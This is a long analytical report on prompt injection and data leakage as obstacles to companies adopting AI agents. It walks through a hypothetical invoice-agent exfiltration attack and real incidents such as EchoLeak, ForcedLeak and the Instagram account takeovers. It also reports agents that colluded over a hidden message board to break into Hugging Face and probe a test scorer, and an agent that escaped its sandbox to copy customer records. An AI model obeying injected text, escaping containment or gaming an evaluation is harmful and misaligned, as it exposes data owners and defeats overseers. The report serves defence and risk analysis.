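# Prompt injection and data leakage as limits on company use of AI agents

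## How an AI agent can be manipulated or leak data

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can open files, query a database, run code or send messages, and the result of each step shapes the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. The access agents need for this work creates two risks. One is data leakage, in which confidential information may reach someone who has no right to it, with or without an attacker. The other is prompt injection, in which an outsider may write text that makes the model follow the outsider's instructions.

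For these reasons, six cyber agencies from five countries recommend in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice literally would keep agents away from its accounts, contracts and much of its correspondence. Whether companies hold back in this way, and whether better defences would then bring the sellers of agents much more revenue, depends partly on what can go wrong.

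### Agents, permissions and autonomy

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, offers a working definition in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*: a system that pursues a goal for its user with the help of external tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a looser definition for a study of its customers' agents, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the system plan, observe results and revise the plan, and that people check on it much less often than it acts. A program that asks a clerk's approval before every step is an agent under Anthropic's definition but probably not under the one in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, so counts of agents and totals of the money they earn depend on the definition used.

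How much a company entrusts to an agent depends on the agent's permissions and autonomy. Permissions are what the company allows the agent to read, change or send. Autonomy is how much the agent does before a person must approve or check its work. The two can vary separately. For example, an agent with access to every file may still need a person's approval at each step. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a widely used list of security risks in language-model software, treats excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as separate causes of damage, along with excessive functionality.

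### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A language model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the email that the agent has just opened and the result of its last database query. Developers label each part by source and train models to give some labels more authority than others. This training makes the right behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal states of several models and found that a model's representation of who is speaking depends more on how a passage sounds than on its label.

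In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits a similar flaw. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. A website that looks up customers by name, for example, puts the visitor's entry into an SQL command. If the site is badly written, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database runs the fragment as part of the command. Attackers have used this flaw to copy or alter whole databases for nearly thirty years.

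Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by supplying the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database treats the input as a value even if it looks like a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour the instructions or mark the data for it, but he regards these measures as added to a technology that does not itself make the distinction. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

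That is an informed forecast, not a proof. Part of the difficulty comes from a design choice that researchers can change. An ordinary model represents a word with the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether the word is part of an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model with two embeddings for each token, one for instructions and one for data, so the two are distinct from the first layer onward. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without safety training. They still don't guarantee separation for every input, as a parameterised query does, and experiments will have to show how close defences can come to that guarantee.

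David C notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but before most of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. He fears the same will happen as companies build language models into most of their applications.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the person using the system types the malicious text. The six agencies describe a hypothetical malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. Because its permissions allow both actions, the agent carries them out and destroys records that an investigator would need.

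In indirect injection, an attacker with no access to the system writes something that the agent will later read while doing its job. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score applications, and a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV may get the model to approve them for interview. Anything an outsider could have written is untrusted content, including email, web pages and supplier documents. This form is harder for companies to guard against because they can vet their employees but not everyone who might send them a message. Researchers have also moved towards the indirect form. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 37 papers on attacks, of which 20 dealt with the indirect form and 17 with the direct one.

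Willison complains that many people now use "prompt injection" to mean a user tricking a chatbot into saying what its maker has forbidden, which he calls jailbreaking. He argues that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the AI vendor and fail to see the risk to their own data.

### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a manufacturer with several hundred suppliers sets up an agent to handle accounts payable, the bills the company owes. The agent has permission to read the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, look up suppliers' bank details in the company's ledger, and send email. It checks each invoice against the ledger, writes to the supplier when something does not match, and emails the finance team a list of bills ready for payment.

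Wang and colleagues divide an agent's work into a loop of six steps, and on an ordinary morning the invoice agent runs through them like this:

1. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and a clerk's request to process the new invoices.
2. If the company has connected a document store, the agent fetches whatever bears on the request, such as the rules on payment terms.
3. The model reasons about what to do next, a step that some agents skip.
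4. The model produces a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. Here it calls for the newest invoice.
5. Ordinary software carries out the call.
6. The text of the invoice comes back and joins everything else in the model's context. The loop returns to the second step, and the next tool call asks for that supplier's bank details.

An attacker could send an invoice that contains plausible figures and an instruction to the model. The instruction has no effect until the agent opens the invoice, which puts the attacker's text in the same context as the clerk's request. If the model follows the instruction, it uses its tools to collect the bank details of every supplier in the ledger and email them to the attacker. The attacker has not stolen a password or logged in to the company's network. Every tool call was within the permissions the company had granted,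 so the records show an authorised agent using authorised tools. The six agencies describe the same problem in a scenario where an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, and leaves audit logs that look legitimate.

Forbidding the agent to act on anything it finds in an invoice would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent most of the work, because the agent's next step depends on the invoice's amount, due date and purchase-order number. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and report that existing tests of defences largely leave them out. This makes any defence that works by ignoring what the agent reads look better than it is.

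### Three conditions for theft

Theft through the invoice agent required a combination of permissions that Willison called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The ledger supplies the private data, the invoices are the untrusted content, and email is the way out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. Without the ledger, there is nothing worth stealing. If the agent sees no text from outsiders, the attacker's instruction never reaches it. If it can email only addresses on an approved list, it cannot send the data to a stranger.

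The three conditions often occur together because each is an ordinary reason to have an agent. Willison notes that private data is among the things people most often connect to an agent, and that a single email tool brings in untrusted content when it opens the inbox. The ways data can leave are harder to count than they seem, because any tool that can request a web page can also send information to whoever runs that page. Willison adds that vendors usually fix their own products quickly once a researcher reports a flaw of this kind, but can do little for a customer who connects tools from several sources and creates the three conditions without noticing.

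The three conditions cover only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers*. If the manufacturer also let its agent update the ledger when a supplier reports a new bank account, an attacker could get the agent to replace a genuine account number with the attacker's own. The next payment would then go to the attacker, although no confidential information had left the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the last condition to any ability to change the state of a system or to communicate externally. It advises that, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person who approves its actions. The wider condition fits the research on attacks. In Wang and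 colleagues' collection, which covers attacks on plain models as well as agents, 30 of the 37 papers describe attacks meant to make a system do the wrong thing, and only four describe attacks aimed at confidential data.

Under Meta's rule, the accounts-payable agent cannot run unsupervised because its job requires all three properties. A clerk has to review what it proposes to send or change, so the agent saves less labour than it was supposed to.

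### Four worries behind the word "security"

A manager who says in a survey that security keeps the company from using agents could mean several things. One is a worry about the vendor. The invoice agent sends the text of every invoice, and every ledger entry it looks up, to a model that usually runs on another company's servers. The manufacturer may want to know how long the vendor keeps that text, who can read it there, and whether the vendor will train models on it. These questions don't involve an attacker, and the manufacturer can address them through contracts, retention settings and audits.

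An agent can also leak data inside the company when it has more access than it needs. The six agencies mention a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An employee who asks such an agent an innocent question may get an answer drawn from files they were never supposed to see. An agent's memory can cause the same kind of leak over time. Among the failures Syed and colleagues list is an agent that recalls one user's health data in a later session.

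Manipulation by outsiders, the danger in the forged invoice, is the only worry of the four that a defence against prompt injection addresses directly.

Finally, an agent can exceed its instructions even when nobody has attacked it. Syed and colleagues describe an agent that deletes files still in use because their names contain the word "old". The agencies describe one that is told to keep a system running and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that agents work with less human oversight and so have more room to misread what users intend. The accounts-payable agent could pay the same bill twice by mistake, or send a valued supplier a string of unfounded complaints.

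An error and an attack can look the same to a finance department, and OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damage whatever caused the model to malfunction. But while narrower permissions limit the harm from careless access, outsiders and mistakes, even a perfect filter for malicious text would not prevent mistakes or resolve questions about the vendor. A survey that records only "security" as a concern therefore cannot show how many respondents would change their plans if prompt injection were no longer a threat.

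### The claim in five premises

The claim that better security would bring in much more revenue from agents rests on a chain of five premises:

1. Outsiders can hijack the agents that companies use, or get data out of them.
2. Companies withhold permissions and autonomy from agents for that reason.
3. Withholding them costs the sellers of agents revenue.
4. Developers can build a credible defence, meaning one that holds up against adaptive attacks (attacks designed with knowledge of the defence) and whose effect a buyer can verify.
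5. Given such a defence, companies would lift the limits, and the revenue would follow.

Either premise could be false while the other is true. Successful attacks would establish the first but would not show that finance directors know about them. The second concerns motive, and the obstacle a company names may not be the binding constraint, the limit whose removal would by itself change what the company does. The manufacturer might refuse to let its agent change bank details for fear of forged invoices. It might also refuse because its auditors have always wanted two people to approve such changes, in which case a defence against injection would not change its decision.

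The third premise depends largely on how vendors charge. If the manufacturer pays a fixed fee for each user, an agent that only drafts emails earns the vendor as much as one that sends them. If it pays by the amount of work done, the vendor earns less when the manufacturer withholds a permission. The fourth premise requires both that a defence works and that buyers can tell it works. A defence could meet only one of these requirements, and one that works is of little commercial use if buyers cannot distinguish it from one that does not. The fifth premise can fail even when the other four hold. A finance director who trusts the defence completely may still want a person to release every payment, because the agent can also misread a genuine invoice.

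## What attacks and leaks have happened so far

Security researchers have repeatedly hijacked AI agents that large companies use every day, or extracted data from them. Criminals have far fewer known successes, and the best documented one hit the users of a social network, not a company's own files.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching that person's emails, documents and other work data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security firm, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending the employee a single email. The employee would not have to click on anything. When Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, it would follow the instructions in it and leak confidential material from whatever else it was reading at the time.

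*EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, describes how the attack evaded a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch injected text and bypassed a safeguard that redacted links. The data left in a web address that led to the attacker's server. Willison noted that a dozen products had already had the same weakness. The mailbox met two of his three conditions by supplying both the private data and the untrusted content.

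Microsoft had repaired the flaw by June 2025, and customers did not need to do anything. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, in The Hacker News, reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft also said that no attacker had reached user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Customers largely have to take Microsoft's word for this, since the service runs on its servers and the flaw stayed open for about five months after Aim reported it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but they mean that the product was in commercial use, not that the attack had a known victim.

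### ForcedLeak

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to build agents that work with their customer records. Salesforce also supplies a web form through which outsiders can leave their details for the sales team. In July 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that an outsider could use the form to plant instructions for an agent. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent searched the customer database for sensitive information about potential customers and sent it outside the company.

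Salesforce used a list of approved web addresses to limit where its agents could send output, but the registration of one address had lapsed. Noma's researchers registered it, for five dollars according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), and the data arrived in their server logs. An approved list is one of the simplest ways to remove the third condition for theft, but this one failed because nobody had kept it up to date.

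Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. It took back the expired address and corrected the list. It also stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, The Hacker News (2025) reported. These changes block this route for leaking data, but they don't stop an agent from treating a stranger's message as an instruction. An attacker might still use an agent to do other harm, such as altering a record.

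SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes what attackers could have done, though its headline suggests a crime. The leak that Willison recounts was Noma's own demonstration. SecurityWeek also mentions that Noma had recently raised $100 million for a product that protects AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from firms that look for these flaws and usually sell a remedy, which is a reason to discount their estimates of how common attacks are. The flaws themselves are less in doubt, because Microsoft and Salesforce confirmed them by fixing them.

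A vendor may also decline to call an agent's behaviour a flaw. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, planted instructions in a support ticket and got a group of cooperating ServiceNow agents to email him data from someone else's ticket. ServiceNow told him the system was working as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company updated its documentation and warned customers by email, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks only a human check would fix the problem, but concedes this would undercut the point of automating the work.

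### Office agents in 2026

A year after EchoLeak, the data security company Varonis found another way to steal emails and authentication codes through Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time with a manipulated link. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as SearchLeak, before any known malicious use, The Next Web reported in June 2026. Varonis advised customers to limit how much Copilot could search, so that a future flaw would expose less. In August Microsoft patched another leak that Varonis had found, which affected both the personal and business versions of Copilot, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

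Brodt and colleagues list two more successful attacks on Microsoft's assistants, from August 2024 and January 2026, bringing the total to five in two years. Each repair closed one route, and researchers then found another. This is roughly what one would expect if the assistants still fail to separate data from instructions. A buyer can reasonably assume that Copilot has more flaws of this type, although there is no record of a criminal using one.

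### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026 Meta introduced a support assistant on Instagram for people locked out of their accounts. Outsiders found that the assistant would add a new email address to someone else's account and send a password-reset code there. They took over accounts belonging to the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official, as well as the dormant Obama White House account. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the attackers defaced some accounts with pro-Iranian images and claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

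Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 affected people. The filing dates the breach to April 17, which Security Boulevard (2026) takes to be the day of the first attack. Meta discovered the problem on May 31, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the Nebraska attorney general. The thefts therefore began within weeks of the launch and continued for more than six weeks. The Decoder reported that Meta then disabled the assistant, cancelled the reset links and made the affected users choose new passwords.

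Sources disagree on whether this was prompt injection. Security experts who spoke to Reuters classified it as such (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Meta's lawyer blamed a software bug and wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended," in a letter quoted in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026). The Decoder describes the bug as one that let attackers send reset links to unverified email addresses. The two accounts are compatible, because the assistant accepted a stranger's request and the software behind it carried out the request without checking whose address it was.

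Under either explanation, ordinary software could have prevented the takeovers by refusing to send a code to an unverified address, however persuasive the request. Krebs on Security reported that, according to the hackers, their method failed on accounts with a second login step, even though the same model handled the requests. The assistant also had all three properties that Meta's own Agents Rule of Two, published the year before, allows together only under supervision.

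This case is the strongest evidence on record for the first premise, because outsiders misused an agent at scale and people lost control of their accounts. It is weaker evidence about the invoice agent from the previous section, because the attackers spoke to the assistant directly, as any user could, rather than hiding text in a document that an employee had asked it to read. They also did not take Meta's confidential files.

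### How elaborate the attacks have become

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all label that hides how much the attacks have changed, and they use the term only for the attacker's way in. They divide an attack into seven stages, borrowing the idea of a "kill chain" from conventional security. The attacker gets text into the model's context, overcomes the model's restrictions, looks for useful files and tools, makes the attack persist into later sessions, opens a channel for sending new instructions, spreads the attack to other agents or users, and finally does the damage. An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 went through more than five.

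| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

By this count, 22 cases reached at least four stages, one more than the "at least twenty-one" in the paper's abstract. The share rose from none of the three cases in 2023 to 15 of the 21 in the latest period. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak each reached four stages because the attacker's text could remain in a mailbox or database until the agent retrieved it.

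The rising numbers are some evidence of what is possible, but very little evidence of how often it happens. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers. Researchers have reason to publish more elaborate attacks as simple ones stop being news, so the average number of stages would rise even if criminals did nothing new. The number of stages also doesn't measure damage. An attack that extracted personnel data through the AI features of Notion, a note-taking service, needed only three stages.

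Brodt and colleagues single out one theft of money, which took three steps. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. But Freysa was a public contest in which players paid for the chance to persuade the agent, and the money was the prize.

Data leaked in all eight cases that Brodt and colleagues class as attacks on office software. In the research literature, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that most attacks aim to make a system do the wrong thing. The difference probably reflects what the office products could do. An attacker can get little except information from an assistant that mainly searches and summarises, but could get more from an agent with permission to pay bills. Seven of the 21 most recent cases involved coding tools, where attackers often aim to run programs on a developer's computer.

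Injected text also turns up outside demonstrations. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint found a phishing email with hidden instructions meant to keep an AI-based mail filter busy so that the email might slip past it. The Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that sought data from their users' computers, as part of its measures against abuse. It promised to stop after the practice came to light, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A count of planted instructions would therefore include those from companies trying to protect their own services as well as those from criminals.

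### Agents that nobody manipulated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test's scorer worked. No outsider had planted anything for the agents to read, so the incident falls under the fourth worry, that an agent exceeds its instructions.

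A similar but smaller incident happened in October, when a researcher was testing a hacking agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The agent escaped and copied customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that supplies software to developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) bases this account on WorkOS's bulletin, which relies on what the researcher told the company. WorkOS also listed four gaps in its own security that had let the agent in.

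Tighter sandboxes might have prevented both intrusions, but better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented either. The agents' task was only loosely comparable to ordinary office work, because the operators had set them to practise breaking into computers.

### Why incident rates disagree

Estimates of how many companies have had trouble with AI differ widely. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, about 8 percent of organisations reported an AI-related incident, the same share as a year earlier. Proofpoint, which sells data security products, found that half of organisations with AI security controls reported an incident, according to TechInformed. The surveys ran at about the same time, McKinsey's in December 2025 and January 2026 and Proofpoint's in January. Chance cannot explain the gap, because McKinsey's figure, based on about 500 respondents, would have a margin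 of error of two or three percentage points if the sample were random.

Differences in definition explain part of the gap between the two surveys. Proofpoint counted "suspicious or confirmed" incidents, so its half could include companies that investigated an odd email and found nothing. McKinsey does not define an incident in its article. Its respondents named inaccuracy as a relevant risk slightly more often than cybersecurity, so some of the 8 percent may have had an AI system that gave wrong answers, with no attacker involved. In Proofpoint's survey, 53 percent of the organisations with an incident had seen threat activity in AI assistants or agents, against 67 percent in email. If the 53 percent also holds among the companies with controls, roughly a quarter of those companies had a suspected or confirmed problem in an assistant or agent, which is still about three times McKinsey's figure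 for AI incidents of every kind.

The two companies also surveyed different people. Proofpoint surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals, who see alerts as part of their job, and its sample leaned towards senior staff at large enterprises. McKinsey's respondents worked on AI governance, risk management or investment decisions, and some may never hear of an alert that the security team dealt with. Proofpoint's figure of one half covers only the 63 percent of organisations in its sample that had AI security controls. Companies probably buy such controls because they use AI heavily, and the controls produce alerts for them to report.

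A company's size alone can greatly affect its chance of having an incident. For example, if every department had a 1 percent chance of an incident each year, independently of the others, a company with ten departments would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one incident a year, and a company with seventy would have about a 50 percent chance. Both figures would be correct, but neither would measure how likely a particular agent is to be attacked.

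Incident databases have the same problem with definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. Its entry *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists the flaw as having directly caused harm through data theft, although Microsoft had found no evidence of malicious use. Part of the entry is AI-generated, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. A count of attacks that included such entries would include flaws that researchers discovered but that are not known to have been exploited.

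For the first premise, McKinsey's figure is a better guide than Proofpoint's to how many companies have noticed something they would call an incident. Neither figure measures how many agents have been hijacked.

### Fear and confirmed losses

A sceptic could reasonably argue that companies are more afraid than past incidents justify. EchoLeak and SearchLeak have no known victims, and ForcedLeak is known from a demonstration. McKinsey's rate did not rise in a year when companies were adopting agents. Some of the most popular stories are also untrue. Posts claiming that users had turned McDonald's support bot into a free programming assistant spread widely in 2026, but an internal investigation found no evidence of it, a person familiar with the matter said in Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*. Chipotle said that a similar post about its own bot was doctored and that the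 bot did not use generative AI.

Victims may not notice attacks or may not report them. More than half of Proofpoint's respondents were not fully confident that their controls would detect a compromised AI system. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by the software company AvePoint, 21.1 percent of organisations could not account for agents that employees might be using without approval. Both sponsors sell products for this problem, but the Instagram case also suggests that attacks can go unnoticed. Meta took more than six weeks to discover the thefts, even though the victims could see that they had lost their accounts. If an invoice agent secretly copied a company's ledger to an outsider, the company would have no such complaints to alert it.

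Companies also have little reason to publish the leaks they do find. The Instagram figure became public because Meta had to notify state authorities about people's personal data. A stolen price list or draft contract usually creates no such duty. Under-reporting is therefore likely, but that does not show how large the hidden losses are, and a lack of reports is not evidence of many thefts.

The other reply is that losses are low because companies limit what their agents can do. An agent that can only draft emails gives an attacker little to steal and no way to send it out. The Instagram case also supports this. Meta gave an assistant power over accounts and opened it to the public, and thieves were exploiting it within weeks. But limited permissions can't explain why no theft through Copilot has come to light, since Copilot met all three conditions for theft. More likely explanations are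 that researchers found the flaws first, that Microsoft could repair them for every customer at once, and that criminals had easier ways to get into a mailbox, such as a stolen password.

That last advantage may disappear as agents gain permission to move money or change records, because a successful manipulation would then be more profitable. A finance director deciding whether to let an invoice agent change suppliers' bank details needs to know what happens to companies that grant that permission. An incident rate averaged over all companies is a poor guide, because most of them may not have granted it.

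## What companies say is holding them back

The second premise is that companies withhold permissions and autonomy from agents because they fear hijacking or leaks. Much of the evidence comes from surveys with conflicting results. Security usually ranks first in surveys of managers by consultants and software vendors. Engineers who build agents more often name unreliable output, and companies that considered AI and decided against it mostly name a lack of skills.

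### Stated barriers and binding constraints

A stated barrier is an obstacle that a respondent says is holding the company back. Removing it may or may not let the company go ahead. Suppose that 100 manufacturers are considering the invoice agent and 65 of them name security as an obstacle. If 40 of those 65 also have nobody who can maintain such an agent, a perfect defence would let at most 25 of the 65 go ahead, even though all 65 answered honestly.

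Many companies that worry about the security of agents would still not insist on controls when renewing software. Okta, which sells login and access-control software, commissioned a study of 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 83 percent named data leakage as a concern about agents, and 69 percent said that security concerns were slowing adoption. But only 17 percent said that controls on agents would be a "significant requirement" when they renewed their most expensive software. Another 59 percent expected such controls to have a strong positive influence on the decision, and 22 percent expected a moderate one. These answers describe what respondents expected to do, not what they did at renewal.

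McKinsey found a similar gap in its trust survey. For almost every type of risk, more companies considered it relevant than were working to reduce it, and the gap was especially wide for personal privacy and intellectual property. Some of these companies may want to act but not know how. Nearly 60 percent named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible-AI practices, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. A shortage of people who can run the controls could by itself limit company use of agents, and a better filter for malicious text would not fix that shortage.

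Companies may also misjudge their own motives. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what businesses had said about AI with what happened later. Businesses' forecasts of their own AI use had become accurate, TechInformed reported. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. The comparison covers reasons for adopting AI, and reasons for holding back may be more reliable.

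### Surveys that put security first

Nearly two-thirds of respondents to McKinsey's trust survey named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. This is the best survey evidence for the second premise because the question was about agents, not AI in general, and McKinsey, a consultancy, has less to gain from the answer than a company that sells security software.

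McKinsey reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents consider security and risk concerns the top barrier, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of companies are waiting for better security. The answer option combined security with "risk", which could include an agent making mistakes. The respondents also included risk managers, who are likely to think of risk first. McKinsey also describes security and risk concerns as the obstacle that respondents cited most often. If respondents could choose several obstacles, fewer than two-thirds may have put security first.

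Security vendors report larger numbers. Apono, which sells software for managing access to company systems, found that 98 percent of cybersecurity respondents had seen security and data concerns slow down agent projects, add review steps or reduce their scope. According to the trade magazine 24x7, 77 percent reported a moderate slowdown or added scrutiny, which could include companies that did an extra review and still launched on schedule. The other 21 percent reported significant delays or a reduced scope, and this is the figure that bears on the second premise. Every respondent also agreed that an attack on an agent would do more damage than a traditional cyberattack, and that unanimity suggests a narrow sample or a leading question.

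Dynatrace, which makes software-monitoring tools, surveyed 919 senior leaders at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. SecurityBrief UK reported the results under the headline *Security fears keep half of agentic AI stuck in pilots* (2026). The headline combines two separate findings, that about half of the companies' agent projects were still pilots or proofs of concept and that 52 percent of the leaders cited security, privacy or compliance as a barrier. Almost as many, 51 percent, cited the difficulty of managing and monitoring agents at scale, and 44 percent a shortage of skilled staff or training. Any of these barriers could have kept a project in its pilot stage. Dynatrace's chief technology strategist attributed the caution to a need for confidence that agents would behave "reliably and as intended", which is at least as much about mistakes as about attackers.

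Docker, which makes tools for running software in isolated containers, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision-makers. Forty percent named security as their top blocker when building agents, while 60 percent of organisations already had agents in production, though these may not be the same organisations. Two-thirds of the respondents who were further along with agents used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. But Docker described most teams as adopting the protocol in "leap-of-faith mode", without the security guarantees they would expect from mature software. Large companies still expanded their use of agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share scaling them rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year.

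A vendor's interest influences which people it surveys, which options it offers them and which result it puts in the press release, but it doesn't make the answers false. Security also came first in a Harvard Business Review survey reported by Fortune (2025), though by a smaller margin. In that survey, 31 percent cited cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, 23 percent cited the quality of the output and 22 percent cited business processes that were not ready. Security's top ranking therefore does not depend entirely on who pays for the survey, although the size of its lead may.

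### Engineers who build agents

The evidence most often set against these surveys comes from the people who build agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues from several universities and companies interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen had an agent in full production and six were running final pilots. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes and covered the system's design, its evaluation and the obstacles to using it. The researchers also distributed an online questionnaire with 47 optional questions at agent-development events and through professional networks. It drew 306 valid responses, and the main analysis uses the 86 that described agents in production or pilots.

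Respondents ranked five groups of challenges. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, scalability and speed, came first for 38 percent, compliance and user trust for 17 percent, and transparency and governance for 3 percent. These figures appear to contradict McKinsey's, since practitioners with working agents seem to care much more about whether the agent works than about whether it is safe.

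The figures can't support that conclusion, because only 29 people answered the question. The percentages correspond to eleven, five and one of them. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the true share for technical performance could be anywhere from about 20 to 55 percent. More importantly, none of the three figures measures security. Pan and colleagues put "security and adversarial robustness" under system integration and validation, along with testing and connections to older software. The other twelve respondents ranked either that group or data and model integrity first, and there is no way to tell how many of them were thinking of attackers.

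The sample also excludes the companies that matter most for the second premise, those whose security departments vetoed an agent, because they have no deployed agent to describe. Pan and colleagues studied deployed systems to learn how successful teams work, and they present their findings as evidence of leading-edge practice, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

In interviews, teams told the researchers that they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and that they achieved security largely by restricting what their agents could do. Six teams made their agents read-only. One of these agents investigates failures in live software, writes bug reports and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three teams kept agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. One of these agents updates old code in a mirrored copy, and other software verifies its changes before they reach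 the real system. Another team put a layer of its own software between the agent and its production tools. One team gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around these limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

These restrictions protect against both mistakes and attacks. A read-only agent can't damage a live system, whether it misunderstands a log file or follows an instruction that somebody planted in one. A team that made its agent read-only for reliability may never have had to list security as a challenge. The low priority that these teams give security is therefore compatible with the second premise, since they had already withheld the permission that would make an attack harmful. But it weakens the fifth premise, that companies would lift their limits if they had a credible defence. Even without prompt injection,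 the engineers would still want to check the agent's plan before anyone changed a live system.

Pan and colleagues found the same mixture of motives for other limits on agents. In their survey, 68 percent of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. The interviewed teams attributed such limits to the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning and the time it took. Teams released agents to their own employees first to reduce both reliability and security risks. In five of the 20 cases, connecting an agent to older systems limited its functions or narrowed its use because those systems had security and compliance requirements, some of which were probably older than the agent.

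Of the fewer than 30 respondents who answered a question about data, 69 percent said their agents retrieved confidential or sensitive information. Teams dealt with privacy mainly through contracts. One healthcare team, for instance, relied on an agreement that barred the model provider from training on its patients' records. Such an agreement limits how the vendor uses the records, but it doesn't stop an outsider from getting the agent to send one elsewhere.

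### Change management and silos

SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* (2026) instead cites a McKinsey survey of business leaders to say that change management and "siloed ways of working", meaning departments that don't share information or plans, hold back agents at scale. McKinsey's own figures support a weaker version of this claim.

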